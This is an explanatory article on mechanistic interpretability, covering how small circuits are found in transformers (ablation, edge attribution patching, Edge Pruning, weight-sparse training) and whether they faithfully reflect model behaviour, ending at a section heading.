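# Do sparse explanations of neural networks hold up? Small circuits and their faithfulness to model behaviour

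## What a sparse explanation claims

A sparse explanation of a neural network attributes the network's behaviour on some task, or on one input, to a small part of the network, such as a few neurons, connections, or components of its weights. Such explanations belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a network has learned. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers usually search for the small part and then test it by switching off the rest of the network. If the behaviour persists, how much they have learned depends on what they meant by saying that the small part "does" the task.

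A string in Python, for example, must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, report that a handful of units is enough to choose the matching mark in one of their small models. One neuron detects where the opening quotation mark is, a second encodes whether it is single or double, and a later attention head copies that information to the position where the string ends.

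### The transformer as a graph

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights are numbers learned during training and then kept the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, which depend on the input.

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Every layer also takes its input from the stream, so the stream works as a channel between layers and does no processing of its own.

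Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position so far, and turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention pattern. The head's output at position $i$ is

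$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share that falls on position $j$, $v_j$ is the value vector there, and $W_O$ is a matrix of weights that maps the mixture back into the residual stream. In the string example the key is large at the opening quotation mark, so most of the share falls there, and the value carries the kind of mark.

The other kind of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the entries of the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds the result to the stream through another set of weights. Before each layer, layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size. This complicates removing parts of a network, because the effect of one contribution depends on how large the others are. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits,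 one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers can draw all this as a graph. A node is a unit whose activation someone could remove, and an edge connects two nodes when the output of one enters the input of the other. Researchers choose how fine to make the graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses whole attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes. Even at this coarse level, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges. Gao and colleagues use single neurons, single channels within a head, and single entries that a layer reads from the stream or writes to it, so each of their edges is one nonzero weight.

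### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes or edges that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines the circuit's output as whatever the full model outputs after every node outside the circuit is knocked out, so researchers can run the circuit they propose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that circuits are not the only way to model a mechanism. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, as machines that step through a list of discrete states.

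Ablation, or knocking out, means replacing an activation or a weight with a reference value. The simplest choice is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a node's average value as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a node's activation with its average over a set of inputs and so removes only what varies across them. Another option is the node's value on a different input. Hanna and colleagues do this with matched pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which differ only in the word that decides between "are" and "is". An ablated network therefore keeps its full size, but most of its activations are held at values the researcher chose, and a different choice can make a different circuit look right.

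Researchers measure how well the ablated network does with metrics such as cross-entropy and KL divergence. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, averaged over examples, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and it is 0 only when the two are identical. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches a cross-entropy of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct quotation mark.

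Cross-entropy compares the circuit's output with the right answer, while KL divergence compares it with the model's output, so a circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how language models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 189 attention heads, with other heads ablated, did better at this task than the intact model, which means that the circuit and the model behave differently.

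### Four claims

Someone who says that a few units close the string may mean any of the following.

- The units are sufficient: ablate everything else, and the network still predicts the right mark.
- The units are necessary: ablate them and leave everything else alone, and the network fails.
- The units are complete: nothing outside them contributes to how the model closes strings.
- The explanation is mechanistically faithful: inside the intact model, the units work in the way that the explanation describes.

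Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuit was sufficient and necessary. Mean-ablating every node outside the circuit preserved the task loss (the cross-entropy on the narrow task), and ablating the few nodes inside it badly damaged performance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, bases its case on these two results. They are stronger evidence than many circuit claims have, but they don't settle whether the circuit is complete or mechanistically faithful. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

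A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary or complete. Suppose a model has two separate routes for closing strings, A and B, and gets the answer right whenever at least one of them works. A researcher finds route A. It still closes the string when everything else is ablated, so it is sufficient. But B closes the string when only A is ablated, so A is not necessary. A is also not complete, because B is active on every input too.

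Suppose the researcher studies route A with the rest of the network ablated, and sees that its attention head attends equally to all positions. The head still passes on the kind of quotation mark, because the value vectors are close to zero everywhere except at quotation marks. The researcher reports an averaging algorithm. But in the intact model, the same head finds the opening mark by matching a query with a key, so the report describes an algorithm the model does not run.

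Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then breaks off as John hands a drink to someone, so that the right next word is "Mary". They identified heads that copy the right name to the output and ablated them all at once. The gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found a faulty account of an attention head when applying Gao and colleagues' method to simple English sentences. The task was to predict "he" or "she" after a name. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The search for a small circuit removed that head's query and key units, so the head attended uniformly in the circuit, which still had a low task loss.

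A circuit can be both sufficient and necessary for a task and still be incomplete. GPT-2 small also contains attention heads that make the correct name less likely. A circuit without these heads can still do the task, and removing that circuit can still break the model, but the explanation omits something that affects the output on ordinary inputs. Even a complete explanation may describe the wrong algorithm. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders, which are trained to replace a network's MLP layers using features that are rarely active. In a toy network with a known algorithm, the transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, so the explanation matched the network's behaviour but misdescribed its structure.

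Even a circuit's sufficiency depends on which parts of the model the researcher leaves running. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 attention heads and covers 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position. They did not ablate the MLP layers in their main experiments, and when they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So the heads are sufficient when the MLPs are left running, but a reader who sees only the 1.1% figure could easily miss this.

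### Why researchers want few parts

People have to read these explanations. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. Nobody can do the same for a whole network with billions of weights.

Neural networks are hard to explain partly because of their size, and partly because in many of them a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, so knowing when it is active does not reveal what it is for. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. It defines a feature as a property of the input that a network represents, and treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the paper's simplest experiment, a tiny network had to pass five features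 through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones at oblique angles. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but the interference seldom does harm because rare features seldom occur together.

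Elhage and colleagues also conjecture that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger networks with very few connections. If they are right, there is a sparse structure to find, but it does not line up with the neurons. They also say it is very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones. Some recent evidence suggests that this mismatch with neurons is a smaller problem than many had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a few active features.

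All of this gives researchers a reason to look for small explanations, but not to believe a particular one because it is small. A search for a circuit covers a vast number of candidates (100 nodes alone have about 10³⁰ subsets), and one of them may well produce the right answers in a different way from the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this and found that several different circuits could replicate the same model's behaviour, and that one circuit could be interpreted in several ways. The problem gets worse with few test inputs. As *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out, a circuit can agree with the model on one input and compute a very different function everywhere else.

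Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit matched the model's average output more closely than a larger one but was a worse explanation. They compared their 26 heads with a reduced version that lacked the substitute heads and the heads that push against the right name. The full model's average gap between the two logits was 3.56. The reduced circuit came within 0.1 of that, and the larger one within 0.46. But when the team knocked out further heads at random, or a whole class at a time, the reduced circuit performed well below the full model under the same removals, which showed how much it had left out.

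### Three kinds of sparsity

The word "sparse" covers different properties, and papers do not always say which one they mean. A model has sparse weights if most of its weights are zero, and these weights are the same for every input. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A model has sparse activations if only a few units are active on any one input, though different inputs can activate different units. Activations in the same models are mildly sparse, with about 1 in 4 nonzero. An explanation is sparse if it includes few parts of the model. The number of parts depends on the task, the accuracy required and the ablation method, as well as on the model.

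A model can have one of these properties without the others. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, but almost all of their weights are nonzero. The weights in a small circuit for one task may also be used for other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can be part of many circuits and contribute something different to each.

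Whether sparse weights lead to small explanations seems to depend on how the weights became sparse. Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training and found circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models trained without this constraint) that predict text about equally well. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined vision transformers after pruning, which removed a large share of their weights, and found slightly larger circuits. Circuits included 7.3% of the attention heads and MLP units in the original model, and between 0.45 and 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned models. The search setting affected circuit size far more than pruning did. Raising the penalty on circuit size fourfold shrank circuits in the original model from 20.6% to 7.5% of its nodes.

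## How a small circuit is cut out of a network

Nobody can test every subset of a network's parts, so researchers take shortcuts. Most of these are either ranking methods or mask-learning methods. In a ranking method, researchers estimate how much each edge matters and keep the edges with the highest scores. In a mask-learning method, they attach an adjustable number to every part and tune all the numbers together by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks, until few parts are left and the network can still do the task. Gao and colleagues learn masks on models they trained to have few weights.

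### Ranking edges

The direct way to find out how much an edge matters is activation patching. Researchers take a matched pair of inputs, such as the two sentences about the cabinet, and call one clean and the other corrupted. They run the model on the clean input but swap the activation $e$ on one edge for its value $e'$ on the corrupted one. The edge's score is the resulting change in some loss $L$:

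$$|L(x \mid e \leftarrow e') - L(x)|$$

Testing each edge takes a separate run of the model. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automated this work. It removes each edge in turn, leaves it out if the result changes by less than a threshold, and continues with the smaller graph. As Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues point out in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of edges, and CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges.

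Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the many runs with an estimate. A single backward pass, the step in training that computes how the loss responds to small changes, gives the slope of the loss with respect to every activation in the network. If the loss were a straight line, the effect of a swap would equal the slope times the size of the swap:

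$$L(x \mid e \leftarrow e') - L(x) \approx (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes this product for all edges using two forward passes and one backward pass. The circuit consists of the $k$ edges whose products have the largest absolute values. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that attribution patching also reduced the need for human supervision of the search.

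The estimates are rough because the loss is not linear. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the true patching effects and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the estimates explained about a quarter of the variation. They were also about twice as large as the true effects. On two of three tasks, EAP was still better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand. This is a modest standard because hand-made circuits contain errors too, as the researchers acknowledge. The best results on the documentation task came from running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

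EAP fails completely where the slope is zero, and this always happens when the loss is the KL divergence from the full model. The intact model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the loss is flat in every direction at that point and every edge scores 0. Hanna and colleagues solved this in 2024 by averaging slopes along a path, a technique called integrated gradients, which turns EAP into EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the corrupted and the clean input in $m$ steps, run the model on each blend, and score the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as

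$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted inputs, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of those inputs, and the slope is taken at the input of $v$. Five steps are enough in practice, so the method is still fast.

In a made-up example, two routes, $a$ and $b$, each carry the answer, and the loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - a - b)$. Each route has the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Exact activation patching gives each route a score of 0, because the loss stays at 0 when only one is patched. EAP also gives both a score of 0, because the loss is flat around the clean input. EAP-IG instead averages the slope over blends of the two inputs, which weaken both routes together. With five steps, the slope is −1 at one fifth and two fifths of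 the way from the corrupted input to the clean one, and 0 at the other three steps. Each route therefore scores 0.4, so EAP-IG keeps both routes, while exact patching would discard them.

On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits matched the model's performance as well as EAP circuits or better. The gap was widest on subject-verb agreement. EAP ranked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and without that edge its circuits did nothing useful until they had 1,000 edges. On Wang and colleagues' task of completing a sentence with the right name, though, both approximations levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 80%. On another task, a version of EAP-IG that used KL divergence reproduced the model's performance in full with 2,000 edges, which exact patching never did.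 The researchers cautioned that this circuit might have scored well because it missed heads that push against the right answer.

### Learning a mask

A score for a single edge doesn't capture how edges work together. If two edges matter only in combination, or if one can replace the other, the importance of each depends on whether the other is still active. Researchers who learn a mask adjust all its entries at once, while most of the network is already ablated, so the search takes these interactions into account.

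Bhaskar and colleagues developed the best-known version for edges in 2024, under the name Edge Pruning. They froze the model's weights and gave each edge from node $j$ to node $i$ a mask value $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, which sets the mixture of clean and corrupted activation that node $i$ receives:

$$\text{input to } i = \sum_j \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right)$$

In this formula, $y_j$ is the output of node $j$ during the run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted input. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask values to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, while a penalty pushes the number of open edges towards a target. To get values of exactly 0 or 1, the researchers draw each value from a noisy S-shaped curve, stretch it slightly beyond that range, and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. After training, they round any values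 still between 0 and 1. They also had to add a second mask for whole nodes, because with edge masks alone the search tended to stop while too many edges were still open.

Earlier attempts to learn masks did worse than ACDC, but they removed whole nodes or heads rather than individual edges. On the name-completion task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning used 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method and matched the full model just as closely. It also recovered the exact circuits in two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, one of the few settings where the correct circuit is known in advance. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits with 0.04% of the edges (about 1,550) that matched the model's performance at evaluating Boolean expressions.

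*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two kinds of search. It first uses EAP scores to narrow the graph, then uses Edge Pruning to learn a mask on the remaining edges. The first step has to keep many edges, because some heads in the name-completion circuit get low scores individually and matter only in combination with other heads.

A learned mask is optimised to make the circuit's output good, so a good output is weaker evidence for the mask than for a ranking of edges. The scores in a ranking do not guarantee that the top 1% of edges can do the task, so finding that they can is informative. With a learned mask, researchers need some other test to show that the model uses the same parts.

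### Training a model with few weights

In an ordinary network, circuits made of single neurons and channels tend to be too large to read. Gao and colleagues therefore changed the network before searching it for circuits. Their models are GPT-2-style transformers, most with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. They trained the models on Python code written by OpenAI's own language models. Of this code, 25 billion tokens were intended to resemble the full range of Python, and 10 billion were especially simple and repetitive. The researchers hoped the simpler code would make interesting circuits visible in small models, but they did not test this.

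Each model starts out dense. After every training step, the researchers keep the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The fraction they keep is the same for every matrix and shrinks steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can come back if an update makes it larger in absolute value than one of those kept. The same rule applies to the token embeddings and biases. The researchers also tried an established method that makes the number of nonzero weights differentiable and penalises it directly, but it produced slightly worse models at every level of sparsity.

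To keep the models workable, the researchers usually left each neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer of them would "die" (stop contributing anything). They also added one dense component, a table that contributes a fixed score for each possible next token based on the current one. Without it, the model would have to use its few weights to memorise which tokens commonly follow each other.

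A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many channels. When Gao and colleagues reduced the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size, its circuits got smaller but it predicted text less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The researchers report trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

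### Pruning it to a circuit

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string with the matching quotation mark. In others, it chooses whether to open a file for reading or writing based on the file's name, whether to use `.add` or `+=` based on whether a variable began as a set or a string, and whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

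Each node $i$ gets a trainable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and a step function turns this number into a mask value $m_i$. If $\tau_i$ is above zero, $m_i$ is 1 and the node works normally. Otherwise $m_i$ is 0 and the node is stuck at $\bar{x}_i$, its average activation over the pretraining data:

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; m_i\, x_i + (1 - m_i)\, \bar{x}_i$$

The same mask applies to every prompt and every position in the text. Gao and colleagues stress this in a summary of their work on the AI Alignment Forum, where they call their circuits global. Their circuits therefore differ from explanations of a single input and from Wang and colleagues' circuit, which uses particular heads only at particular positions.

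A step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the step, so gradient descent would never move $\tau_i$. The researchers use the step function when they run the model, but in the backward pass they substitute the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. This substitute, called a surrogate gradient, is biased but tells the optimiser roughly which way to go. The quantity it minimises is

$$\text{task cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

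The sum is the number of nodes kept, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. The researchers start tuning $\lambda$ at 0.0001, where dropping 100 nodes offsets a rise of 0.01 in the cross-entropy.

After training the mask, the researchers look for the smallest number of nodes with which the circuit reaches the target cross-entropy of 0.15. This sometimes differs substantially from the number that training settled on. For each combination of model and task, they also tune $\lambda$, the learning rate and other search settings over 256 pruning runs. The first runs generally give poor circuits, and later runs give far better ones. A reported circuit size therefore depends on how thorough the search was as well as on the model. With the same models and targets, ranking by attribution gave far larger circuits than the learned masks did.

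Pruned circuits are often badly calibrated, so as a last step before measuring the loss, the researchers fit a scale and a shift to the final logits. This changes what meeting the target means. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and a circuit puts the right one ahead by 0.5. That token then has a probability of 62%, and the cross-entropy is 0.47, far from the target. Multiplying the logits by four raises the lead to 2 and the probability to 88%, and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.13. The circuit now meets the target without any added nodes. It already ranked the two tokens correctly, but the full model's confidence came from parts that the circuit lacks. Gao and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this refit is principled in general. In their bracket-counting circuit, rescaling replaced a final MLP layer that the search had kept. The researchers could remove the layer by multiplying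 the output of an attention layer instead, which they describe as equivalent to the refit.

### What the circuits look like

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models is an average across tasks, and it was roughly the same at every target loss that Gao and colleagues tried. They mainly measure size by counting edges, which may explain some of the gap. Almost every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so 10 channels that feed 10 neurons make 100 edges, while the same 20 nodes in a sparse model might have only a few edges between them. But a later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and, less consistently, on the third. Its author nevertheless disputes that the circuits reflect what the model does.

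The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons are in the first MLP layer. The first detects an opening quotation mark and is positive for either kind, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 takes its key from the first neuron and its value from the second. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so where the head attends depends only on the key. OpenAI's plain-language account lists five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel.

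The researchers checked some of this on ordinary code, outside the task. Fixing the query at a constant value across the pretraining data raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for a zero-ablation baseline, so treating the query as constant has little effect on the model's performance. The node that carries the result out of the attention head is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node because its pattern is unusually clear, and they say other nodes are less clear.

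The circuit's four main components (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel) have 41 edges in all. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the explanation leaves out the other 32, which connect the same components to the rest of the network. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following them, without knowing the task. This would be infeasible in most language models, where a neuron has thousands of connections.

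The bracket-counting circuit is messier. The model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 2 combines these into a value that is large at each opening bracket. The head's query is nearly zero, so it attends equally to every token so far and outputs the average of that value, which the model uses as its measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. When the average is low, the head's attention goes to a fixed alternative called an attention sink, so the head contributes to `]]` only when the average is high enough.

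Gao and colleagues had to edit the search's result by hand to reach this circuit's simplest form, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the drawing omits another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have a further 1,217 edges. Most of the omitted attention channels seemed to amplify the depth signal, so the researchers deleted that layer and multiplied the signal by a constant. To justify this, they replaced the layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier signal, which raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007. Zeroing the contribution raised it by 0.004. The replacement therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what the layer adds to this channel. The researchers warn that such rescaling is powerful and can hide superposition if used freely, and they doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data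 from the task.

They interpreted one more circuit, which recalls whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the code assigns the variable, one attention head copies its name onto the token `set()` or the empty string. When the name appears later, a second head uses the name to look up that token and copies the type to where the model needs it. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges in total. The researchers present this as a partial account of how the model does the task.

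The detailed evidence covers three hand-picked tasks out of 20. For the other 17, the evidence is mostly circuit sizes and ablation tests of whether each circuit is sufficient and necessary. In the necessity test, deleting even a small circuit severely impaired the model on the task, and deleting a larger one did slightly more harm. Deleting a circuit unrelated to the model's own method would be unlikely to do this much damage, but deleting one that captures only part of that method could.

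*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* provides evidence about the trained model that does not depend on pruning or on a choice of task. The study examined individual nonzero weights in the MLP layers of one of Gao and colleagues' models. For each weight, it gave a language model the places in the text where ablating the weight changed the predictions most, and had it write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark and before a letter". If a rule is good, ablating the weight everywhere except where the rule applies should barely raise the loss, and ablating it only where the rule applies should raise the loss almost as much as ablating it everywhere.

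In the most readable sparse model, about 15% of the nonzero weights had a short rule for when the weight matters that held up reliably on ten fresh samples of text. Only 1.5% did in a small dense model trained on simple stories, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. The gap between sparse and dense models supports the idea that training with few nonzero weights makes a model easier to read. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable model had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does in those cases.

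### Predicting how the whole model fails

The best evidence for these circuits comes from two predictions about the intact model. If the bracket circuit is right about how the model measures depth, the model uses an average over all the tokens it has seen, and averages are easy to distort.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the second head responds when the average exceeds 0.07. After 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.10, so the model answers `]]`. A flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05, so the model answers `]`. If the nested list is longer, with its two opening brackets spread over 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model should wrongly answer `]`. If a comment before the flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the average rises to 0.10 and the model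 should wrongly answer `]]`.

Gao and colleagues fooled the unpruned model in two ways. Long nested lists made it predict a single bracket, and a comment with unmatched brackets made it predict a double bracket for a flat list. The failures on long lists also followed the strength of the depth signal inside the model, as the explanation implies.

This is stronger evidence than any of the ablations. The researchers made the predictions from the explanation and tested them on inputs unlike those they had used to find the circuit. They did not ablate any part of the model, so the result cannot be an artefact of running the network in an unnatural state. The errors are also peculiar, because a model that matched brackets the way a Python interpreter does would ignore a bracket in a comment, and the length of the list would not affect it.

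The predictions are a good test of one claim in the explanation, that the model averages over the context. They do not depend on which channels carry the signal or on whether the 59 omitted channels and neurons matter, so another circuit that takes an average would have predicted the same failures. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues infer that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. Perhaps dense models take a similar average, but they might struggle with long lists for other reasons, and the attack alone can't show which is true.

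### Costs and limits

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not fill such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Training also wastes computation because many neurons die and the computer still has to calculate updates for all the weights at zero.

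Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that it cannot close it, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need space to route each weight individually. They hope to build a series of interpretable models up to roughly the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but do not expect anyone to train frontier models this way. They have also made preliminary attempts to link sparse models to existing dense ones through learned translations that they call bridges.

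The circuits are messier than the string example suggests. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues find that concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs, though much less than in dense models. Many nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active, so describing when they are active is not enough. The node for bracket depth, for instance, has three distinct levels of activity, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. The search removes only whole nodes, so it cannot remove a single edge between two nodes it keeps. It also often leaves nodes that do nothing, which people then have to delete by hand.

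The researchers also expect that explanations at the level of single channels would be enormous for complex behaviour in capable models, and that other AI systems might have to read them. They raise the more pessimistic possibility that capable models do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their main test and defend mean ablation as a compromise. They found good scores much easier to get with values from a matched input instead of the mean, but the resulting circuits left out too much. In the task about sets and strings, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. If a node carries the name, swapping in its value from the other prompt leaves the name in place, so a circuit can benefit from the node without including it. The average over the pretraining data carries no particular name, so under mean ablation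 the circuit has to include whatever the model uses to track the name.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, in which researchers replace activations with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. In early experiments, the circuits did not do well even on the part of the test that changes only supposedly irrelevant nodes, whose values should be interchangeable with any that occur in ordinary text. Fixing those nodes at their average is a weaker test, because a constant value cannot disturb the circuit by varying between inputs.

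Mean ablation can put the network into a state that never occurs on real text. Gao and colleagues argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and that an unnatural state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That seems right for nodes ablated at random, but the pruning search compares a great many combinations and keeps those with the lowest loss. If an unnatural state happens to improve performance in a few combinations, the search is likely to find them.

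## How faithfulness is scored, and why the score moves

An ablation test produces a raw result, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Researchers usually convert this into a faithfulness score. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with every part ablated, and 1 means it matches the full model. The score depends on the circuit, but also on the prompts, the values that replace the ablated parts, and how researchers average the results.

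### The usual formula

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the mean result over the task's prompts, usually the difference between two logits. $m(N)$ is the full model's result, $m(C)$ is the result with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything ablated.

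Suppose the full model's mean gap is 3.5, the circuit's is 3.2 and the fully ablated model's is 0.5. The circuit recovers 2.7 of a possible 3.0, so it scores 0.9. If the fully ablated model's gap is 2.5 instead, the same circuit recovers 0.7 of a possible 1.0 and scores 0.7, although it falls short of the full model by 0.3 in both cases.

The baseline can also be negative. Mueller and colleagues take their ablation values from a matched prompt that often has a different correct answer, so the fully ablated model tends to give that answer instead. With a baseline of −3.5, the circuit in the example would score 0.96, and a circuit with no preference between the two answers would score 0.5.

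Wang and colleagues used a simpler formula for their name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They divided the circuit's mean gap by the model's, without subtracting a baseline, and reported a score of 87%. With that formula, a fully ablated model with a gap of 2.5 would score 71% in the example above, even though it contains no circuit.

Neither score has to lie between 0 and 1. A circuit scores above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when it leaves out parts of the model that work against that answer. An exact match scores 1, so a score of 1.3 is as far from a match as a score of 0.7.

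### What an average hides

Suppose the baseline is 0 and the model's gap is 3 on every prompt. A circuit has a gap of 5.4 on half the prompts and 0.6 on the other half, so it scores 1.8 on the first half and 0.2 on the second. Its mean gap is 3, so its overall score is a perfect 1, although it does not match the model on any prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a milder version of this in the name-completion circuit. The circuit matched the model reasonably well on average, but the middle half of the prompt scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores that large can arise when the model barely prefers one name over the other. If the model's gap between the names is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%.

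The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's gap by the model's. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Suppose that on one prompt the model's gap is 6 and the circuit's is 4.5, and on another the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1. Dividing the averages gives 85%, so the circuit seems slightly too weak. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%, so the circuit seems much too strong. The name-completion circuit also got substantially higher percentages when Miller and colleagues scored each prompt first.

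Scoring each prompt separately and then averaging gives great weight to prompts on which the model is undecided, while dividing the averages gives them almost none. With either method, the spread of scores also matters. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's score should vary little across the task's prompts, because otherwise researchers may have picked parts whose errors happen to cancel out.

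### What stands in for an ablated part

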